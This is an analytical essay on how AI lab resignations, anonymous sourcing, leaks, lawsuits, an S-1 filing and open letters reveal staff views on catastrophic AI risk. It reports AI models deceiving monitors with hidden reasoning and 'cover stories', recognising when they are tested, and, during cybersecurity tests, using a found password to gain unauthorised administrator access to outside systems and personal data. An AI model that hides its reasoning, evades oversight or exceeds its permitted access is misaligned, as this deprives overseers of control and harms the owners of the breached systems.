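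Zeki's figures give a rough estimate of how many researchers leave. If Anthropic gains 22 people for each one it loses and grows by 152% in a year, then for every 100 researchers it had at the start of the year, about 159 join and 7 leave. At OpenAI, about 118 join and 21 leave. The true numbers may differ because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover a single year.

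At that rate, an OpenAI research staff of 1,000 would lose about 200 people in a year. In 2026, two people who had left OpenAI, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson, explained their objections in essays for national publications. Even if another 18 had objected in posts that got no newspaper coverage, 90% of the 200 would have left without a public complaint.

Many of these people went to a competitor. Zeki found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI, so at least three in five went on building advanced AI. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, stock in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science and disliked being told to build products. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel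 Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, moved to Anthropic. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, founded a start-up now valued at $5.1 billion.

Leaving one AI lab to build the same technology at another is poor evidence that a researcher fears a catastrophe. Someone who does fear one might still move to Anthropic, believing it would be more careful.

Labs with more worried staff don't consistently have higher departure rates either. Anthropic's staff discuss human extinction more openly than staff at other labs do, yet Anthropic loses the fewest people. Fortune reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Fast growth and valuable stock probably explain more of this than employees' estimates of catastrophic risk do.

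### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team's task was to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike, the head of alignment, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough for its research. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2025).

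Leike thought the technology was dangerous, but his complaint was about how OpenAI behaved. He joined Anthropic later the same month, which suggests that he objected more to how OpenAI was building advanced AI than to anyone building it.

That move also weakens Salib's (2024) argument in the Lawfare essay *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that these departures were an alarm because the leavers had given up so much. Salib considered whether OpenAI had simply wound down a team it no longer needed, but rejected this because Leike and Sutskever could easily have switched to well-paid work on making models more capable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they were trying to stay relevant. But Leike had a comparable job at a competitor within days of the essay, so he gave up less than Salib supposed.

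Sutskever explained much less. He was reportedly a driving force behind the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, but his farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Eight months later, according to Fortune, he still had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. By then he had founded a rival company, as Improve the News reported. The studies of exit interviews suggest giving little weight to a polite farewell, so he may have left because he was alarmed, ambitious or both, and counting his exit as a safety resignation would be a guess.

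Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had quit a month before them, saying he had "lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work. In August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He thought the others had left without coordinating, "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products.

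Fourteen of the 30 safety researchers left within eight months. If they had left at the same rate as OpenAI's recent hires in general, about four to seven would have gone, depending on how long those hires had been at the company. The safety researchers therefore seem to have left at two to three times the ordinary rate, or slightly more. This is one of the few cases where anyone can even roughly estimate the selection effect between leavers and stayers.

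The number is still rough because the headcounts are one former employee's estimates. OpenAI had also dissolved the Superalignment team in May, so some people may have left because their jobs had changed. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all the leavers but suspected most shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August and said publicly that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

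More than half of the group stayed. Kokotajlo had friends among them, and said that some had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. The 14 who left made up less than 2% of OpenAI's staff, based on the 770 employees that Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* for 2023. Their departures led to a year of headlines about an exodus.

### February 2026

Several people left three AI labs within a few days in February 2026, and journalists covered the departures as a wave. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* described the common thread as key safety people leaving over ethical concerns, but that description fits some of the departures poorly.

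Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. His letter warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, he also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not say there what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside. He planned to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. His statements show that he was unhappy and worried about the world, but not that he thought AI was likely to kill everyone.

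Hitzig, who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, objected to advertising. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she wrote that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence answers. Hitzig expected the company's need for revenue to lead it to weaken those promises, as she thought had happened at Facebook. This is a serious complaint about privacy and manipulation, but it does not depend on believing that AI poses a risk of extinction.

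Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's co-founders, posted friendly farewells. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had reorganised the company and that this had "required parting ways with some people", so they may not have chosen to go. By April, according to TensorFeed, none of Musk's 11 co-founders remained. These departures don't show that people at xAI were more afraid of catastrophic risk than people at other labs.

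Some safety staff are fired rather than resigning. In January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denied the discrimination. That summer Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left when the company merged its safety and research teams under another manager, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A safety manager can leave because of a reorganisation like this without having changed their view of the risk.

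### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was much more clearly about extinction. Coxon researched pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. He had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and was not on a safety team at either. He is an unusual witness because neither company had hired him for his interest in the danger.

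In his thread on X, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he said he feared superhuman systems and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly to build them. The Next Web explained that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. He told Mills that he quit because of the pressure to win and because models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. Unlike Leike, who went to a competitor, he left the industry, as AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported, so his exit is better evidence of alarm than most.

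*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within three days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had listed nine experts, including Coxon, who it said were warning that AI could kill everyone very soon. Several still worked at the labs. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. The headline slightly misrepresented Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who was more tentative. He wrote that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but saw many ways for AI to go badly at a "frankly terrifying pace".

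These people were presumably already worried. They spoke that week because Coxon's resignation had just reached an enormous audience, which made it easier and more worthwhile for colleagues to speak too. The sudden increase in statements therefore does not show that worry suddenly increased. Thomas's and Wolfe's views are still useful to know, but their statements should not count as independent signs of a trend.

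One person on the list also shows why a quiet exit is hard to interpret. Alex Turner, whose job at Google DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June. He did not join in until September, when he posted that many researchers believe they are building something that could do so. Someone tallying DeepMind's departures that summer could easily have counted him among those leaving for ordinary reasons.

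Contracts and money give leavers like Turner reasons to keep quiet. A leaver may have signed a non-disparagement agreement and may still own company stock, and a public warning could lower the stock's price just as the company prepares to go public. Mills noted that earlier safety leavers, particularly from Google, had left after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested, meaning it was theirs to keep. Leavers may also worry about how a lab will treat friends who stay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he kept some OpenAI equity. Kokotajlo risked far more by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement.

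Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon's announcement. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and repairing its safeguards when something goes wrong. He wrote that this guarantees occasional failures, which are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

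In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Simon (2026) accurately introduced Robinson on NPR as the latest person to quit over AI safety. But Robinson's argument is about how a company manages hazards, and readers can assess it without knowing how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. OpenAI acknowledges that it learns from releases and calls the practice "iterative deployment". Robinson and OpenAI disagree about whether the company can keep learning this way once a failure could be very large.

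Of the nine people who left voluntarily or amicably in these three periods, only Coxon focused his public case on extinction. Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson mainly distrusted OpenAI's handling of dangerous technology. Hitzig objected to advertising, Sharma was too vague to classify, and Sutskever, Wu and Ba made no public complaint when they left.

### Who is left, and who replaces them

Departures also change the average view of the staff who remain, an effect called evaporative cooling. Yudkowsky (2007) took the name from a method physicists use to chill a gas, in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. They hold the atoms in a trap that only unusually fast ones can escape. Each atom that escapes carries away more than the average energy, so the average energy of the rest falls.

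Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that some cults might become more fanatical after a failed prophecy because the doubters leave first. The usual explanation was that members who had given up everything could not admit a mistake. When the flying saucer one group expected failed to land, a member walked out immediately, and Yudkowsky guessed that this person had been restraining the others. He also described an email list that moved to the political left after a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit.

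The people at an AI lab with the most serious doubts about the project are often those who fear the technology most, so their departure should leave the remaining staff less worried on average. Yudkowsky thought a second stage follows, in which those who remain hear fewer objections and push one another further. Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI, telling Goldman that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape which views count as reasonable there.

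Yudkowsky offered anecdotes and no data, but simple arithmetic can show the first stage. This example uses OpenAI's 2023 headcount of 770 and Kokotajlo's figure of 30 safety researchers, with invented risk estimates. If each safety researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and everyone else puts it at 5%, the company's average is 6.0%. After 14 of the safety researchers leave, the average falls to 5.5%, while the median stays at 5%.

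That is a small drop for such widely reported departures. Evaporative cooling can greatly change the average level of concern in a small team, or in a lab where a fifth of the staff is alarmed and half of those people leave. In a large company with few alarmed people, it barely changes the average, even if losing them badly weakens the company's safety work.

Hiring can matter much more. Suppose the company in this example doubles in size. If the newcomers put the risk at 2% on average, the company's average falls from 5.5% to 3.8%. If they put it at 7%, the average rises to 6.3%, which is higher than before anyone left. OpenAI's research staff has grown at nearly this pace, according to Zeki, and Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reported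 in November 2026 that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months. If he is right, about half of the staff arrived after Sharma left. Nobody has published a survey of what the new employees think, so it is unclear which way they have moved the average.

Some people who leave one lab because they are worried join another. Il Sole 24 Ore points out that researchers who left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, complaining that OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. When a worried researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Leike did, the average worry at OpenAI falls, but the average across the two companies stays the same. The industry average falls only when worried people leave the labs altogether, as Coxon did.

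The people who stay can also change their minds. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quoted the post. Clark wrote it a few hours before Coxon's announcement, so Coxon's thread cannot have prompted it. In the example above, an average increase of less than half a percentage point in the estimates of the 756 remaining employees would cancel the effect of all 14 departures, and one alarming set of test results could easily cause an increase of that size.

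### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter asking the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to quit. In Hirschman's terms, this was a call for exit, whereas Coxon had called for voice by urging lab researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

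He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of releasing the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. The labs' chief executives warn about the danger, he wrote, but act as if they have no choice about it. He was also recruiting researchers for independent efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

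Bengio conceded that there were real reasons to stay, especially that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. A researcher who leaves also has no say over who replaces them. Bengio's case for leaving depends on his judgement that insiders have too little influence to justify working for the company. Outsiders can't easily check how much influence insiders have, and insiders may misjudge it themselves.

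He also wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe he could keep doing the work he loved. If this is common, some of the calm among people who stay at the labs comes from a need to justify staying. Their risk estimates would then be sincere but biased, and would differ from leavers' estimates even if both groups had started with the same opinion.

If many safety-minded researchers took Bengio's advice, later evidence about the labs would be harder to interpret. A staff survey in 2027 might show less worry than one in 2026 only because the most worried people had left, and a company could truthfully publish the result as reassurance. To compare the two fairly, an analyst would have to track the same people or include those who had left.

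Outsiders would also learn less from resignations that followed a famous scientist's public appeal, because those researchers may be reacting mostly to the appeal. When Kokotajlo's colleagues gave up one at a time, each may have been reacting to something they had seen at OpenAI.

Finally, the public would lose witnesses to what happens inside the labs. Researchers who left could talk more freely about what they had seen, but their knowledge would soon be out of date. A researcher who quit in October 2026 could describe the models Anthropic or OpenAI had that month, but would have to rely on former colleagues to learn about the next ones.

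## Leaks, anonymous sources and documents forced out by law

People who still work at an AI lab can talk to reporters anonymously or leak documents, and courts and securities law can force a company to disclose things it would rather keep private. The public can then learn the views of people who never resigned and never meant to speak publicly, but someone still chooses what comes out. The source and the reporter choose what to reveal from an anonymous interview, a leaker and an editor choose which leaked documents to publish, and lawyers make most of the choices in a lawsuit.

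### Two dozen anonymous sources

Mills's Axios scoop of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), bases its claim about "many employees" on "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates".

Having more than twenty sources is strong evidence that a debate exists, because otherwise they would all have had to invent it or badly misunderstand what they heard. The companies did not deny it in their published replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

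The story is also good evidence of what the sides are, because one sincere source is enough to show that someone holds a position. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others would stop training. Insiders also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use and sell outsiders only products built with them. People in all these camps could agree that today's strongest models are unsafe to release and still want their employer to do quite different things.

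Two dozen sources cannot establish how many employees are on each side. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000. Even if Mills had picked 24 employees at random and 18 had called the models unsafe to release, the usual margin of error would put the true share anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Mills's sources were people who were willing to talk and whom a reporter could reach, which adds an error that this margin doesn't include.

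The sources outside the two companies might be former employees, investors or non-profit researchers with friends at the labs. They could easily know about an argument, but would have trouble telling how many people were on each side.

The figure of two dozen does not apply to every claim in the story. "Multiple" employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An unstated number of sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Test records could settle the claim about hidden reasoning, but the claim about executives is a judgement, so it matters a lot whether three people shared it or twenty.

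Reporters could make stories based on anonymous sources more informative without exposing anyone. They could state how many sources currently worked at each lab, how many were on safety teams and how many disagreed with the headline. Reporting how many people refused to talk would help most. If 24 of the 30 employees a reporter contacted agreed to talk, and most of those 24 were alarmed, that would be much better evidence of widespread alarm than if the reporter had contacted 400 employees and the same 24 had agreed.

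Anonymity probably raises the speaking ratio, because it removes some of the fear that keeps worried employees quiet but gives calm employees no new reason to call a journalist. A lab's employees could therefore seem more alarmed in anonymous reporting than in public statements, even if none of them had changed their mind.

Reporters' sympathies matter too. Casey Newton of Platformer admitted in 2024 to being "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, because journalism often does the same. Newton was still disappointed by how little the insiders behind that year's open letter disclosed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied doing. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the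 lack of detail. Anonymous sources can give more detail because their employer is less likely to identify them, but readers then know less about who is speaking and why.

### Leaked documents and the missing 95%

An internal document has one clear advantage over an interview because its author usually wrote it for colleagues, not to persuade the public. But someone chose which document to release. If a lab's staff write 10,000 memos in a year and an employee leaks the one that expresses the most fear, the memo proves that one person was frightened but shows very little about the people who wrote the other 9,999.

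Outsiders can rarely tell how much a leak leaves out. The American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks began publishing in November 2010 are an exception. Manning, then an army intelligence analyst, had given WikiLeaks more than 250,000 of these reports from embassies to the State Department. *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure* (Gill and Spirling, 2015) used the serial numbers on the leaked cables to estimate how many others had not leaked.

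Each embassy numbered its cables in order through the year, so even a handful of them gives a clue to the total. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, because the Allies used serial numbers from captured equipment to estimate how many tanks Germany was building in the Second World War. If *k* cables leak, spread evenly through the year, and the highest number among them is *m*, a good estimate of the total is:

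estimated total = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Suppose four cables leak from one embassy, numbered 45, 110, 170 and 240. The embassy must have sent at least 240. The leaked numbers are about 60 apart, so there are probably about 60 more cables above the highest one, and the formula gives 299. About 1.3% of that embassy's cables would have leaked.

A simpler method, called maximum likelihood, chooses the total that makes the leaked numbers most probable. That total is always the highest number seen, here 240, so the method can never overestimate. The two methods differ by a fifth in this example, but they nearly agree when hundreds of cables leak, because *m*/*k* becomes small. Gill and Spirling got very similar results from three such estimators and also tried a method that took the cables' dates into account. They estimated that about 5% of the cables from the period had leaked, which implies a total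 of about five million. The percentage varied a lot by embassy and year, so a historian relying on the leak may have a good picture of one embassy and a very poor one of another.

Their method measures the size of the leak but cannot show whether the leaked cables were typical. If a leaker took only cables about scandals, in a year when scandals happened at a steady rate, the cable numbers would be spread evenly and the estimate of the total would be accurate, yet the collection would make diplomacy look like nothing but scandal. A random 5% of five million documents would be an excellent sample, but if someone chose those 250,000 documents for their content, the large number would not reduce the skew.

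If someone leaked even four of an AI lab's numbered incident reports, outsiders could use the same arithmetic to estimate roughly how many incidents the lab had logged. But staff are more likely to express fear in emails and chat messages, which don't usually have serial numbers.

### What Musk's lawsuit made public

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, which can expose the views of people who did not want to share them. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and Altman for allegedly breaking a promise to keep the company a non-profit. According to a list of exhibits on the website techyes (2026), discovery had produced emails between Altman and Sutskever and private notes by Greg Brockman, another co-founder, before the trial began.

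A few of the emails concern the dangers of AI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Eleven years later, Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic gave a similar reason for continuing their work. In June 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement" of the lab they were planning. In September 2017, Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's goal included preventing a dictatorship based on AGI, and that they feared the structure he wanted would let him become the dictator.

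Altman wrote these emails privately to Musk, who had already warned publicly about AI and whose money and support Altman wanted. Altman therefore had good reason to stress safety whether or not he was afraid. Musk's lawyers also had a reason to exhibit emails like these, since they were arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its original mission. The emails are decent evidence that OpenAI's founders discussed severe risks from the beginning, but weaker evidence of how worried each of them was.

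Brockman had less reason to write for an audience in his own notes. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted them in the January order that sent the case to trial. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked what would take him to $1 billion. He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the other founders' ability to choose and the economics.

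These passages are about money and control, but they don't show that Brockman seldom thought about catastrophe. Musk needed to prove that OpenAI's leaders had lied to him when he donated, so his lawyers looked for remarks about profit. A page about human extinction would hardly have helped their case. The public also doesn't know how many pages of notes there were.

Gonzalez Rogers also limited what the court heard. She warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers, ABC News reported. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she barred Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios as an expert witness. Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, still testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI threatened humanity. Under these rules, the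 trial would have produced little evidence about fear of extinction even if every executive at OpenAI had been terrified of it. Musk lost in May 2026 and said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Sworn testimony can be more useful than a document because lawyers can ask about a specific event. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. That claim was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a rival company, but lying under oath is a crime and the legal department's records could contradict her. The testimony is about how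 OpenAI handled a safety check, not how likely she or Altman thought a catastrophe was.

Evidence from another lawsuit, unsealed in September 2026, revealed a different worry. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, reported that employees of OpenAI and Microsoft had privately warned that their products could replace journalism. The lawsuit was about news content, and anyone who judged OpenAI's staff from that evidence alone would think their main concern was the survival of news publishers.

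### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, called an S-1, describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI.

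The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of how much people there fear a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts for several technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400, and hardly anyone considers quantum computers an extinction risk. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary business problems, such as commitments to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing whether or not customers need it.

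ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence in the filing that drew the most attention, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run it without appropriate safeguards.

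The sentence leaves out who raised the concerns, how many people share them and whether the executives agree. It would be true whether two employees had spoken up or all of them had. Hubinger was far more direct in the September post that Fortune quoted, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, complained in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company was downplaying the danger to sound as normal as possible.

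The lawyers who draft these sections also have reasons to exaggerate. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus left out an important risk, while a company rarely suffers for listing one that never materialises. A careful lawyer will therefore include dangers that the executives consider remote. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how the firms handling Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings would deal with extinction, and included a mock disclosure stating that there was "no guarantee" that the company's products would not cause civilisation to collapse.

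Legal caution can't be the whole explanation, though. SpaceX had to follow the same disclosure rules and also owns an AI lab, yet Mills described Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". Anthropic's leaders may be more afraid, or more willing to admit it. They may also see an advantage in describing the dangers, because a company that markets itself as the careful one needs investors to believe the dangers are real. Anthropic presented the share offering as a step towards reducing AI's risks, and the founders told investors in their letter that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

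The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the same phrase four weeks before the filing became public, so the wording was not a last-minute addition. But the report came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, and Anthropic may have written the warning before the uproar or because of it.

Specific admissions in the filing are better evidence than the general warning. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills described one case in which a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.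 A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident just before selling shares, so the basic facts are probably right, but Anthropic's reassuring interpretation of them is more open to doubt.

The filing also indicates what people at Anthropic think could cause a catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. If one of them were misaligned, it could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm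 from a catastrophic incident.

Lawyers rarely come up with a detailed technical worry like corrupted safety research by themselves, so somebody who understands how Anthropic trains its models probably supplied it. The filing is reasonable evidence that technical staff take this route to disaster seriously, but it doesn't show how many do or how likely they think it is.

### A cherry-picking dispute at ExxonMobil

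When embarrassing documents are published, companies often accuse the publisher of selecting them unfairly. In 2015 journalists used internal papers to report that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming decades earlier. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking and challenged the public to read all the documents it had posted and decide for themselves.

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, both then at Harvard, took up the challenge in a 2017 study of 187 of the company's communications, including the internal papers it had posted, scientific articles by its staff and paid editorials in the *New York Times*. They classified each by its position on climate change. About 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, compared with 12% of the paid editorials.

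ExxonMobil objected to this selection too. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and many of the editorials were Mobil's, so part of the contrast might have been between the two firms. Supran and Oreskes later examined the companies separately, with more editorials, and still concluded that each had misled the public.

They answered the charge by including the documents the company had offered as a fair picture and classifying them all the same way. An AI lab that thinks a leaked memo misrepresents its staff could likewise publish the whole discussion the memo came from. Researchers would still have to ask what the lab had left out, since no company publishes everything.

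### A test for documents

Before using a document or quotation as evidence of what insiders believe, a reader can ask who chose it, how large a set they chose it from, and whether its author was addressing outsiders.

| Evidence | Addressed to outsiders? | Who chose it | Chosen from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations in the Axios scoop | Yes | The sources, then Mills and Axios's editors | Thousands of employees, plus outsiders |
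| WikiLeaks cables | No | Manning, then WikiLeaks | About five million cables |
| Altman's 2015 emails | Partly, since he was courting Musk | Lawyers | Unknown |
| Brockman's notes | No | Lawyers and the judge | Unknown |
| Anthropic's risk factors | Yes | Executives and their lawyers | Everything they could have disclosed |

A document written for outsiders is most believable where it makes its author look bad, as Anthropic's account of the break-ins does. With a private document, it helps to ask what the person who chose it was trying to prove. Brockman's remark about $1 billion is somewhat less reliable as a guide to what usually occupied him, because Musk's lawyers needed remarks of that sort. If they had searched the same notes for greed and produced many pages about human extinction, the fear would be much harder to dismiss.

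If nobody knows how many documents a disclosed one was selected from, it can show that someone held a view but not that the view was common. This seriously limits the value of nearly everything that has come out of the AI labs as evidence of what staff believe. Ideally, a court would order a lab to release every answer to an anonymous staff survey about catastrophic risk, along with the number of people who did not reply. Employees would have written their answers without expecting the public to read them, and neither side's lawyers could have chosen which ones to release.

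## Open letters signed by lab employees

No court has released a survey like that. The nearest substitute is an open letter, because most of the signers still work at the labs and anyone can compare their number with the size of the workforce. But employees can't register disagreement on an open letter, so a missing name could belong to someone who thinks the letter is foolish or to someone who would agree with every word but never saw it.

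### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of about 150 words. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

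The signers asked the US for a way to pace AI, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Stan (2026) explained this on the first day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but headlines such as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) left out the distinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

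The signers also did not specify what the tools would be. Nolan mentions ways to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, commented that the idea of pacing AI needed much more clarity.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at 1,224 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August. Most signers had therefore signed before the statement was public or within hours of its release. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The first day's list probably depended a good deal on whom the organisers and early signers happened to contact.

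### Who signed

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the first day's list of 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask searched the website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures.

| Employer | Signers on the copied list | Signers in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
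|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 (all of Google) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

Across the three companies Trask counted, about 4% of employees had signed.

LinkedIn headcounts are weak denominators for calculating the share of employees who signed. They rely on people's own profiles, so they can include contractors and former employees with outdated profiles, and they miss anyone who doesn't use the site. They also include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. A few of these signed, but if researchers were more willing to sign than other staff, the company-wide figure understates the share of researchers who did.

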